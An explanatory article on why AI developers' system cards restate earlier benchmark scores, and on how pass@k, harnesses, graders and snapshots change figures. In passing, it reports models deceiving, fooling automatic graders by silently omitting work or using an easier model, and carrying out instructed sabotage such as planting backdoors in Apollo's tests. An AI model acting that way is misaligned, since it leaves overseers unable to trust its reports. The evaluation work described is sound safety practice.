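# Why AI labs' system cards revise earlier evaluation results, and how to read the restated figures

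## What system cards report and what it means to revise a result

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, lists the same model's score as 55.7%, before any adjustment for the length of its answers.

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its safety and capability evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one with each major model. The cards usually include scores for a few older models for comparison. When an older model's score differs from the one its developer first published, the new figure is a restated result. One example is GPT-5.4's 55.7%, which OpenAI attributes to an updated implementation of the test. Other restated results come from reporting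 errors or from testing a newer version of the older model. Readers can't tell the reason from the number alone.

### Who writes the cards and who uses the numbers

Developers write system cards about their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens with the company's pre-release tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. Outside organisations also test models, but readers often read their findings in the developer's words. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes OpenAI's summary of a report by the independent lab METR. OpenAI said in a statement printed in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it includes outside findings in its cards "where possible and relevant".

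Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that such documents have become part of public accountability for a model, even when the company keeps the evidence most important to the release decision private. Outsiders cannot rerun a test whose questions are secret, so if the developer restates a score, its explanation may be the only one available.

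The scores feed into release decisions. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI called its evaluations "one part" of its decision-making about safety and deployment. Under its Preparedness Framework, which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, a "High" rating brings extra safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity because the model met all of its "canary thresholds". The company could no longer rule out that the model had the dangerous capability, though it was not certain.

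In biology, OpenAI uses indicative thresholds, which are scores set in advance as a sign that a dangerous capability may be present. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how, with a threshold of 80%, the consensus score of human experts. OpenAI reported 81.67% for GPT-5.5 Pro, or 49 right answers, one more than the 48 needed for 80%. No single test settles the rating, but if a revision changed two of those answers from right to wrong, the model would fall below this threshold.

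Journalists and customers use the numbers to rank models, and footnotes get left out when they do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model it released in September 2026, lists a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, next to 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own software. The comparison spread widely without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different tests, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had left this out.

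### A score belongs to a whole measurement

A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test and sets its tools, memory and limits. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and reported both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

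ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much thinking a model does. Across six settings, the score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max". Oddly, the score with effort at "none" was 35.2%, twice the score at "low". In the Provider Adapter, scores at the same six settings ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. How much the effort setting changes the score therefore depends on the harness.

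This also applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company turned on retained reasoning and compression for Sol. The 7.8% in the launch table is Sol's score without those settings.

A score depends on the model snapshot tested, as well as on the harness and effort. A snapshot is one saved version of a model's weights, and several snapshots can carry the same product name. OpenAI notes in its cards that figures for earlier models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from the values at launch. A new score for "GPT-5.2" may therefore come from a slightly different model than the launch score did.

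A lab can run fewer of a benchmark's tasks and still report the score under the same name. CVE-Bench, which asks a model to break into web applications by exploiting real vulnerabilities, has 40 challenges, but OpenAI ran only 34 of them because of infrastructure problems. GPT-5.4 scored 86.27% on those 34. Its score on all 40 would have been between 73.3%, if it had failed the six missing challenges, and 88.3%, if it had solved them.

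A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then marks the answers, and graders make mistakes. In OpenAI's April card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.868 in the "hate" category on not_unsafe, the share of responses that do not break the company's content policy, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. It left 0.868 in the table and explained the figure in a note.

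The metric turns the marks into one number. It determines, for example, whether a task counts as solved only if the first attempt succeeds or if any of several does, and how refusals are counted. On the 60 laboratory questions, OpenAI scores GPT-5.4 at 65.0%, below the 80% threshold, if refusals count as failures, and at 83.8%, above it, if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes.

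The last item is the budget, which is the amount of text, computation or time that a model may use. On 3 June 2026 Anthropic corrected one phrase in the Opus 4.8 card, from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The correction mentions no change of score. But a score is less impressive when the model has unlimited tokens than when it has a cap, so the original wording made the result look stronger than it was.

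Changing any of these parts can change the score, even though the model keeps its name and, unless the snapshot is what changed, its weights. OpenAI says readers should generally not compare scores in one of its disallowed-content tables with scores from outside that table, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### Four kinds of revision

Revisions differ in how much of the original evidence survives them.

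- *Correcting an error.* The developer reported something other than what it had meant to measure or print. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company changed the score on MMMU-Pro from 70.7% to 70.6% four days after its first round of edits.
- *Running the test again.* The questions stay and the model produces new answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5, planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model, according to OpenAI.
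- *Scoring the same answers by a new rule.* In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, fell from 74.72% to 74.01% because the company marked nine existing answers wrong.
- *Redefining the test.* The name stays, or nearly, and the content changes. MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, had 30 tasks in OpenAI's March card; "MLE-Bench Revised" in OpenAI's July card has 72 and a different way of scoring them.

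The BrowseComp case is the easiest of these to check. Nine answers changed the score by 0.71 points, which fits a test of about 1,270 questions. Anthropic improved its method for detecting answers that the model reached by unintended routes, then applied it to the old answers without rerunning the model. But it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so comparing the other single-agent scores with the 74.01% means comparing results from the older check with a result from the newer one.

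One could also call this correcting an error, since the older check had missed something. The line between the two is not sharp, and a single restated result can involve more than one kind of revision. It still helps to identify which kinds are present, because the old and new figures describe the same behaviour after a rescoring, but after a redefinition they measure different things, and the difference between them does not measure anything in the model.

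Some edits change a label but no scores. Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout the Opus 4.6 card, and OpenAI renamed its category "violence" to "gore" in July without changing the evaluation. A reader who matches results by name will compare different tests or fail to match results from the same test.

### Edits to an old card and new values in a later one

A developer can publish a revised figure either by editing the old card or by reporting the new value in a later card and leaving the old one unchanged.

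Anthropic edited the Sonnet 4.6 card itself and recorded the old score, the new score and the reason in a changelog, the dated list of edits that some cards include. In the 22 September changelog entry of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had revised the model's HealthBench values to correct a misconfiguration, but it did not give the old values. Readers need an earlier copy of the card to find them. Anyone who quotes a score from a card that its developer may edit should therefore note when they read it.

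OpenAI published the new value for GPT-5.4 in a later card. It edited the March card on 24 April, one day after the GPT-5.5 card came out, but the note with that date is above the section on the model's written reasoning and does not explain what changed. The health table still shows 62.6%, so someone who opens only the March card has no reason to suspect that another document on OpenAI's website gives a different figure. OpenAI also issues addenda, and its *Deployment safety* page, which collects its cards, lists several for the GPT-6 models from the autumn of 2026 alone.

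### How far chance can move a score

Some differences between two scores need no revision to explain them. Suppose that a test marks each of n tasks right or wrong, and that a model solves a share p of them. If the developer drew a fresh set of n similar tasks, the score would come out a little differently. The usual measure of that scatter is the standard error of a proportion:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

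Each task scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error, in the same units as the score. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such scores would fall within two standard errors of the true value, here between 40% and 60%.

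A score of 80% on the 60 laboratory questions has a standard error of 5.2 points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.67 points above the threshold, which is about a third of the standard error.

Cards do not always print such ranges. OpenAI's card includes some from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.6 Sol on expert-level hacking challenges. Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6%. The card does not define the "±". If the two results are independent, the uncertainty on the 10-point difference between them is about ±15 points, which is larger than the difference itself. If both models faced the same challenges, comparing them task by task could be more precise. The upper end of Sol's range is 104.8%, an impossible score. Symmetric ranges are unreliable near 0% and 100%, and many of recent models' scores are near 100%.

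The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent and that the developer reports one run instead of the best of several. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports the highest score at any effort level, which tends to push scores up. A second run on the same tasks should differ from the first by less than the formula implies, because only the randomness in the model's answers remains.

The standard error accounts only for the variation that comes from the draw of tasks. A new harness or a stricter grader shifts the score in one direction, and adding more tasks does not average out that shift. On BrowseComp, a score of 74% on about 1,270 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 lost less than that, 0.71 points, but chance played no part in the loss because both scores came from the same answers. For HealthBench, the formula is only a rough guide because the test awards partial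 credit. With 5,000 conversations, it gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, while GPT-5.4's score fell by 6.9 points.

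## How the number of attempts changes a score

Language models rarely answer the same way twice, so developers often let a model try each task several times. They then have to turn the attempts into one score, and different methods can give very different results.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a programming model called Codex-S on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem came with unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% at least once with 100 attempts. When the researchers submitted only the attempt out of the 100 to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

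The model and the problems were the same each time. The 37.7% is the model's pass@1 and the 77.5% is its pass@100, where pass@k is the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k attempts. A user without the tests can't pick this way and would have to settle for something like the 44.5%.

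If a developer reports pass@1 in one card and pass@k in the next, an older model's score will jump even though the model hasn't changed.

### The standard estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any of them works. Chen and colleagues point out that this gives a noisy result. They made a larger number of attempts, n, at each task (200 in their paper), counted the successes, c, and calculated

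pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula follows from a simple thought experiment. Draw k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws. A draw contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every success, and one minus the fraction is the chance of catching at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, no draw can miss, and the task scores 100%. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. The developer then averages the result over all tasks.

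If the attempts are independent and use the same settings, any k of them are as good as k fresh ones. Each possible draw of k attempts gives the correct score on average, so the average over all draws does too, and it varies less than the score from a single draw.

Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the measured success rate, is biased. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the shortcut gives 0%. One succeeds half the time, and it gives 75%. Both succeed the remaining quarter of the time, and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%, which is too low. The standard formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, for an average of 75%.

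The shortcut's bias hardly matters when there are many attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still teaches the 2021 formula, gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for an example with 50 successes in 200 attempts. The formula actually yields 0.948, while the shortcut yields 0.944. With 16 attempts, the gap between the two methods can exceed 20 percentage points.

The label pass@1 does not show how many attempts per problem were used to calculate the score. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on programming benchmarks, notes that most developers of code models report pass@1 but that the number of attempts varies widely. The StarCoder team used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models it could access only through a paid interface. On 164 problems, the randomness in a model's answers alone adds a standard error of at most 0.3 points with 200 attempts per problem, 0.9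 points with 20, and 3.9 points with one.

Developers who change k may also change the model's temperature, which controls how varied its answers are. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of many attempts has to work. When a developer tunes the temperature separately for each metric, the two scores come from different attempts, and nobody can recalculate one from the other's raw data.

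### Sixteen attempts at a hacking challenge

OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges are hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs 16 rollouts, or complete attempts, on each challenge and calculates pass@12. Four cards describe this procedure, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, to the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026.

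Suppose one of the 16 rollouts succeeds. Pass@1 is then 1/16, or 6.25%. For pass@12, C(15, 12) is 455 and C(16, 12) is 1,820, so the score is 1 − 455/1,820 = 75%. The same result follows without the formula, because a random draw of 12 of the 16 rollouts has a 12 in 16 chance of including the successful one.

| Successes in 16 rollouts | pass@1 | pass@12 | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
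| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pass@12 gives nearly the same score to a model that solves a challenge twice in 16 attempts as to one that solves it every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the new model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on these challenges and concludes that "peak" performance had not materially changed. The word "peak" is accurate because the scores could have matched even if one model were several times as reliable as the other.

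Pass@12 estimates vary widely between runs when a model rarely solves a challenge. If a model solves a challenge in 5% of attempts, its true pass@12 is 46%. With 16 rollouts, though, it has about a 44% chance of no successes, which scores 0%, and about a 37% chance of one success, which scores 75%. Otherwise, it scores 95% or more. These errors average out over many challenges or repetitions, but on a small set of hard challenges, a second run of the same model could give a noticeably different score.

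OpenAI also says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" but does not explain the phrase. It may have run several sets of 16, with different prompts or tools, and reported the highest-scoring set, which would tend to raise the figure. Or it may have picked the 12 most successful of the 16 rollouts. A single success would then score 100% instead of 75%, making the metric equivalent to pass@16. The first reading seems more natural, since there would be little reason to call the second pass@12, but the wording allows both.

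In July OpenAI switched to a harder set of 63 challenges, and in describing the new set it gave neither the number of rollouts nor the k in pass@k. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. No whole number of challenges out of 63 gives that score (61 would be 96.8%), so OpenAI probably combined several attempts per challenge. The result could be either pass@1 or pass@12.

### Why an average pass@1 cannot be converted into pass@k

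For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cards usually give only the average over many tasks, which is not enough to calculate pass@k. For example, two models could both have a pass@1 of 50%. If the first has a 50% chance on every task, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is still 50%, and more attempts would not raise it.

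Real tests lie between these extremes. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. If the model had a 36% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, pass@10 would be about 99%. With the actual rates it is 63%, because ten attempts almost guarantee a solution to the easiest problem but rarely produce one for the hardest.

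If the average pass@1 is m, the true pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. It can't be lower than m because extra attempts never reduce the score, and it reaches the upper limit when all tasks are equally hard. For m = 50% and k = 5, the range is 50% to 97%, which is usually too wide to be of much help.

The ranking of two models can also depend on k. In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) reports results on MLE-bench, its set of machine-learning competitions, where success means winning at least a bronze medal. With ten attempts, o1-preview succeeded in 37% of competitions, the finished o1 model in 24%, and a version of o1 without safety training in 27%. With fewer attempts, o1-preview and o1 performed about equally, so o1 looks like a step back at pass@10 but not at pass@1.

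Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports both the number of scenarios solved and the average success rate for CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI's April card, GPT-5.5 solved seven scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved five. Their average success rates were 26% and 9%. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 1.4 times as many scenarios as GPT-5.4, but its average success rate was nearly three times as high. If Irregular weighted the scenarios equally, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 41% of its attempts at the seven scenarios it solved, and GPT-5.4 in about 20% of its attempts at its five. Much of the improvement was in reliability, which the number of scenarios solved doesn't measure.

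### Other ways to combine attempts

**Averaging only the valid attempts.** SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix by writing patches. For the o1 card, OpenAI gave each model five tries per problem and reported pass@1, but averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty patch. A problem counted as failed if all five patches were empty. If a model returned three empty patches, one wrong patch and one correct patch, ordinary pass@1 for that problem would be one in five, or 20%. Under OpenAI's rule, it would be one in two, or 50%.

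The rule can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, and it most helps models that tend to return nothing when stuck. OpenAI reported 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1, a gap equal to two problems out of 500. It did not report how often each model returned an empty patch, so readers cannot tell which would score higher under the ordinary definition. Anyone who reruns these models and counts empty patches as failures will probably get lower scores because of the scoring rule rather than any difference in the models.

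For CVE-Bench, which tests breaking into web applications, OpenAI reports "pass@1 over 3 rollouts", the average success rate across three attempts at each challenge. With 34 challenges there are 102 attempts, so each is worth almost one percentage point. GPT-5.4's score of 86.27% matches 88 successes. OpenAI gives 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which would be 92 and 89 successes, a difference of three.

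The average also doesn't show how the failures were spread across challenges. GPT-5.4's 14 failures could fall on 14 different challenges, each of which it solved on the other two attempts. Its score for solving a challenge at least once in three attempts would then be 100%. If it instead failed all three attempts on four challenges and two more attempts on other challenges, that score would be 88%.

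OpenAI scored o1 on multiple-choice questions from its own job interviews by "cons@32" (short for "consensus"), a majority vote in which the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts. Pass@k would make no sense here because, with four answer choices, random guessing finds the right one at least once in five attempts 76% of the time, and almost always in 32 attempts.

Voting amplifies a model's tendency to be right or wrong on a question. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two choices, a vote over 32 attempts will be right about 87% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote will be right only about 13% of the time. Unlike pass@32, cons@32 can therefore be lower than pass@1. A user could also apply voting without knowing the correct answers.

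OpenAI's cyber range is a set of simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, as in the last column of the table above. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial passes a scenario 56% of the time, so two models with exactly that chance would get different results on it about half the time. In March, GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios (73.33%) and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%). That difference of one scenario could easily be luck.

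OpenAI's score on ExploitBench, which it added in July, combines partial results from five attempts. The benchmark awards up to 16 points for each of 41 known flaws in a browser component, depending on how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. OpenAI credits every point that any attempt earned, so the combined score can exceed that of the best single attempt. For example, if one attempt earns eight points on a flaw and another earns a different four, the model receives 12.

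The meaning of "one attempt" also varies. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel. One attempt by Pro may therefore use far more computation than one by GPT-5.5, so a higher pass@1 for Pro is not evidence of better weights.

### UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.5

In its April card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% ± 12.9% at pass@5 and 66.7% ± 15.9% at pass@1 on the expert-level hacking tasks of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% ± 19.8% at pass@5 and 52.4% ± 19.2% at pass@1. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model UK AISI had tested, but the second-highest pass@1.

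In July, OpenAI reported scores of 85.0% ± 11.6% for GPT-5.5 and 95.0% ± 9.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without naming the metric. GPT-5.5's score fell by 5.5 points between April and July if the 85.0% is a pass@5, but rose by 18.3 points if it is a pass@1.

All four April scores fit fractions of 21: 90.5% is 19/21, 71.4% is 15/21, 66.7% is 14/21 and 52.4% is 11/21. The July scores fit 19/20 and 17/20. This suggests that UK AISI used 21 tasks in the spring and 20 in the summer, though OpenAI does not say so.

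The "±" figures support the same conclusion and also give evidence about how the tasks were scored. When each task is marked solved or unsolved, a common 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, with n − 1 instead of n under the square root, where n is the number of tasks. This gives ±12.9 points for 19 of 21 tasks and ±19.8 for 15 of 21, which are exactly the ranges in the April card for pass@5. For 19 of 20 it gives ±9.8, which matches Sol's range in July. For 17 of 20 it gives ±16.1, but OpenAI printed ±11.6 for GPT-5.5.

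A range that narrow requires partial scores on at least some tasks, such as 60% on a task the model solved in three of five attempts. Averaging attempts for pass@1 produces such scores. The pass@1 ranges in April were also narrower than the formula would give. So 85.0% is probably a pass@1, and Sol's 95.0% would also be one if Sol solved 19 tasks on every attempt and never solved the remaining task. This inference is uncertain because the figures are rounded and a pass@5 estimated from more than five attempts would also involve partial scores.

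Dropping one task cannot explain the change under either reading. If the results on the other 20 tasks stayed the same, pass@1 could rise to 70% at most, and pass@5 would be at least 90%. UK AISI must have run new attempts or changed something else. OpenAI gives no reason, but a higher token limit in July might have raised the score, since UK AISI had found in April that performance kept improving up to its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

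### Apollo's sabotage scores

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has a set of short machine-learning tasks in which it explicitly instructs the model to sabotage another model, for instance by training a hidden backdoor into it. Scores run up to 1.00, with credit for partial success. For such scores the counterpart of pass@k is best-of-k, the highest score in k attempts. If the n scores for a task are sorted from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, the expected best of k is the sum of

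sᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

over all i from k to n. The factor after sᵢ is the chance that sᵢ is the highest score in a random draw of k. When every score is 0 or 1, the sum equals the formula for pass@k.

OpenAI's March card gives GPT-5.4 "a mean sabotage score of 0.56 (best-of-10: 0.74)" and calls this comparable to GPT-5.2 but below GPT-5.3-Codex, for which it lists 0.88 without naming the metric. The February card for GPT-5.3-Codex identifies 0.88 as a "mean best-of-10 score". The comparable figure for GPT-5.4 is therefore 0.74, which is almost equal to GPT-5.2's 0.75 on the same metric and 0.14 below GPT-5.3-Codex's score. Comparing 0.56 with 0.88 would wrongly suggest that sabotage ability had dropped by more than a third.

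In April, OpenAI reported a mean score of 0.67 for GPT-5.5. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage than the strongest earlier versions it had tested, which had mean scores of 0.61 and 0.55. The April summary gives no best-of-10 score for GPT-5.5, so its result can't be compared directly with those in the February card, and setting the 0.67 beside the 0.88 would wrongly suggest another decline.

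### Corrections of the label itself

A developer that discovers it has labeled a pass@k score as pass@1, or the reverse, could publish a notice saying so. The evaluation sections discussed here, from six OpenAI cards published between December 2024 and July 2026, contain no such notice. Other OpenAI cards may have one, as may Anthropic's reports on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

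The closest thing is a note in the GPT-5.6 card, dated 27 June. OpenAI writes that it updated some of the plots showing how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, "to have consistent data aggregation between plots". OpenAI doesn't give the old values or the old method.

At least one label in these cards looks wrong. The o1 card has a table of laboratory-related computer tasks, such as finding a genome file in a public archive. The columns are headed "pass@10", but the title describes the entries as a "success rate over 10 rollouts", and they include 10%, 17% and 83%. For a single task with ten rollouts, pass@10 can only be 0% or 100%, so the entries must be ordinary success rates (pass@1). Even then, ten rollouts can't produce 17% or 83%. Those figures would fit one and five successes out of six, so some rollouts may be missing.

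The pass@10 heading makes the models look weaker than they were. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o scores 10% in one column, presumably because it succeeded once in ten attempts, which would make its real pass@10 on that task 100%. OpenAI based its conclusion that models could not yet automate such work on the low success rates, so the heading does not affect it.

### Whether a model can do something at all, and whether it can do it reliably

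Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily retry and recognise a success. For example, in the o1 card, OpenAI reported pass@128 for coding questions from its job interviews, because the questions include the unit tests, so a candidate could check all 128 programs and submit one that works. It used pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, because a software engineer has to submit a fix without seeing the final tests.

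In many attacks, such as breaking into a computer, the attacker usually knows when an attempt has worked. If failed attempts have few consequences, the attacker can keep trying, and a 5% success rate means about 20 attempts per success. Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, would then understate the danger.

A model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) matters more when failed attempts have consequences. OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench because it wants to know how cheaply a model can find weaknesses, and because many failed attempts might alert a defender. In the December 2025 addendum, OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. It found GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating in cybersecurity.

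It is less clear what score meets this standard. OpenAI wrote in the December addendum that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the threshold on CVE-Bench, but in the February card it reported that model's score as 87%. In March it wrote that GPT-5.4, which scored 86.27%, met all of its thresholds. The December measurement may have been lower than the February one, or OpenAI may have changed the threshold. It is not possible to tell which from the text of the cards.

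Retries can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If an operation has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the operation about once in a thousand attempts without retries. If it can check each step and try up to five times, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole operation 73% of the time. OpenAI makes a related point about biology, where experiments are slow and expensive and one unreliable step can hold back an entire project. In that setting, pass@1 on the weakest step is a better guide than pass@k.

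High values of k also magnify grading errors, because a single wrongly accepted attempt is enough to pass a task when only one success is required. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a task that the model never solves has a 15% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts. The o1 card describes errors of this sort on some of the hardest tasks, such as setting up a server that runs a particular language model. Models occasionally passed the automatic grader on these tasks, but OpenAI's staff read every passing attempt and found that the models had silently left out major parts or, in several cases, used an easier model than the one requested. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes.

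For safeguards, only the worst attempt matters. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of attempts at a forbidden request scores 99% per attempt, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. OpenAI therefore reports a "worst-case" success rate for the defender in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In July it warned that this rate varies more when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the grader then have to withstand every attack.

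## 2024 and 2025: which version of a model was measured, and the first published corrections

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, some of the scores in its system card were lower than those of o1-preview, the trial version it replaced. OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at a set of hacking challenges. o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level challenges, compared with 50% for o1-preview, 13% of the college-level ones, compared with 25%, and 13% of the professional-level ones, compared with 16%. o1 also scored lower on MLE-bench when each model had ten attempts. The results puzzled users who had found the new model better. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier snapshot of o1 than the one it released.

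### The snapshots behind the o1 card

The o1 system card reports tests of several snapshots of the model. OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests, including the hacking challenges, on what it called a "near-final" model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint. Outside testers who probed the model by hand used various snapshots between October and early December. OpenAI also reported that an automatic monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but by its own description those responses came from o1-preview.

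OpenAI warned twice in the card that the released model's numbers might differ. It wrote that they "may vary slightly" at the start of the section on safety challenges, and repeated the warning without "slightly" in the Preparedness section. OpenAI did not specify the snapshot or the direction of any change in either warning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the dispute in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The analyst Dylan Patel wrote on release day that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon wrote in another thread that the Preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the real o1 beat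 o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the paper. The answer was that fast progress forces the company to write more system cards, and that these evaluations are meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off what it can do.

That defence is weakest for safety evaluations, because a low score on a weaker snapshot is poor evidence that a stronger model is safe. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its Preparedness results were a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or fine-tuning might bring out more ability. Mowshowitz objected that a release decision needs an upper bound. OpenAI had rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and he thought OpenAI could have misclassified the model in one of those areas, though he would have been surprised if the correct rating were High. On 11 December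 he asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and two days later he had not received a substantive reply.

The card supports part of roon's account. OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which is consistent with the snapshot being bad at following instructions. But the card doesn't show that the released model was better, and OpenAI's critics had only roon's word for that.

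Mowshowitz claimed more than the evidence supported. Roon spoke of "some" benchmarks and of the Preparedness tests, but Mowshowitz treated the refusal and jailbreak results as coming from the wrong model too. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had written that METR had an earlier checkpoint. Both mistakes are easy to make because the card discloses so little about snapshots.

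The hacking section also contains an early restated result. OpenAI noted that the scores "differ slightly" from those in the September card for o1-preview and o1-mini because it had updated its method. It did not repeat the old scores or describe the update. If OpenAI applied the new method to both o1 and o1-preview, as seems likely, the update does not explain why o1 scored lower.

### o3 becomes "o3-preview"

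The early version of OpenAI's next model, o3, was stronger than the later one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. The test used 100 non-public tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that people find easy.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a dated notice of this to the top of its December article. In a post that TechCrunch reprinted, its co-founder Mike Knoop announced that the organisation was relabelling its past o3 results as "preview". The leaderboard already used that label. Before the release, Knoop had explained that it reflected uncertainty about the price, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than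 originally estimated*. After 16 April, it indicated that the tested model was different from the released one.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days after o3's release, lists how the released version differed from the preview. It was a different model, which could also take in images and which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products. It also had less computation available. OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the benchmark, but had not trained the released model on it directly. The two ARC Prize articles disagree slightly about how large that part was. The December article gives it as 75% of the public training set, and the April article as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which also includes test tasks.

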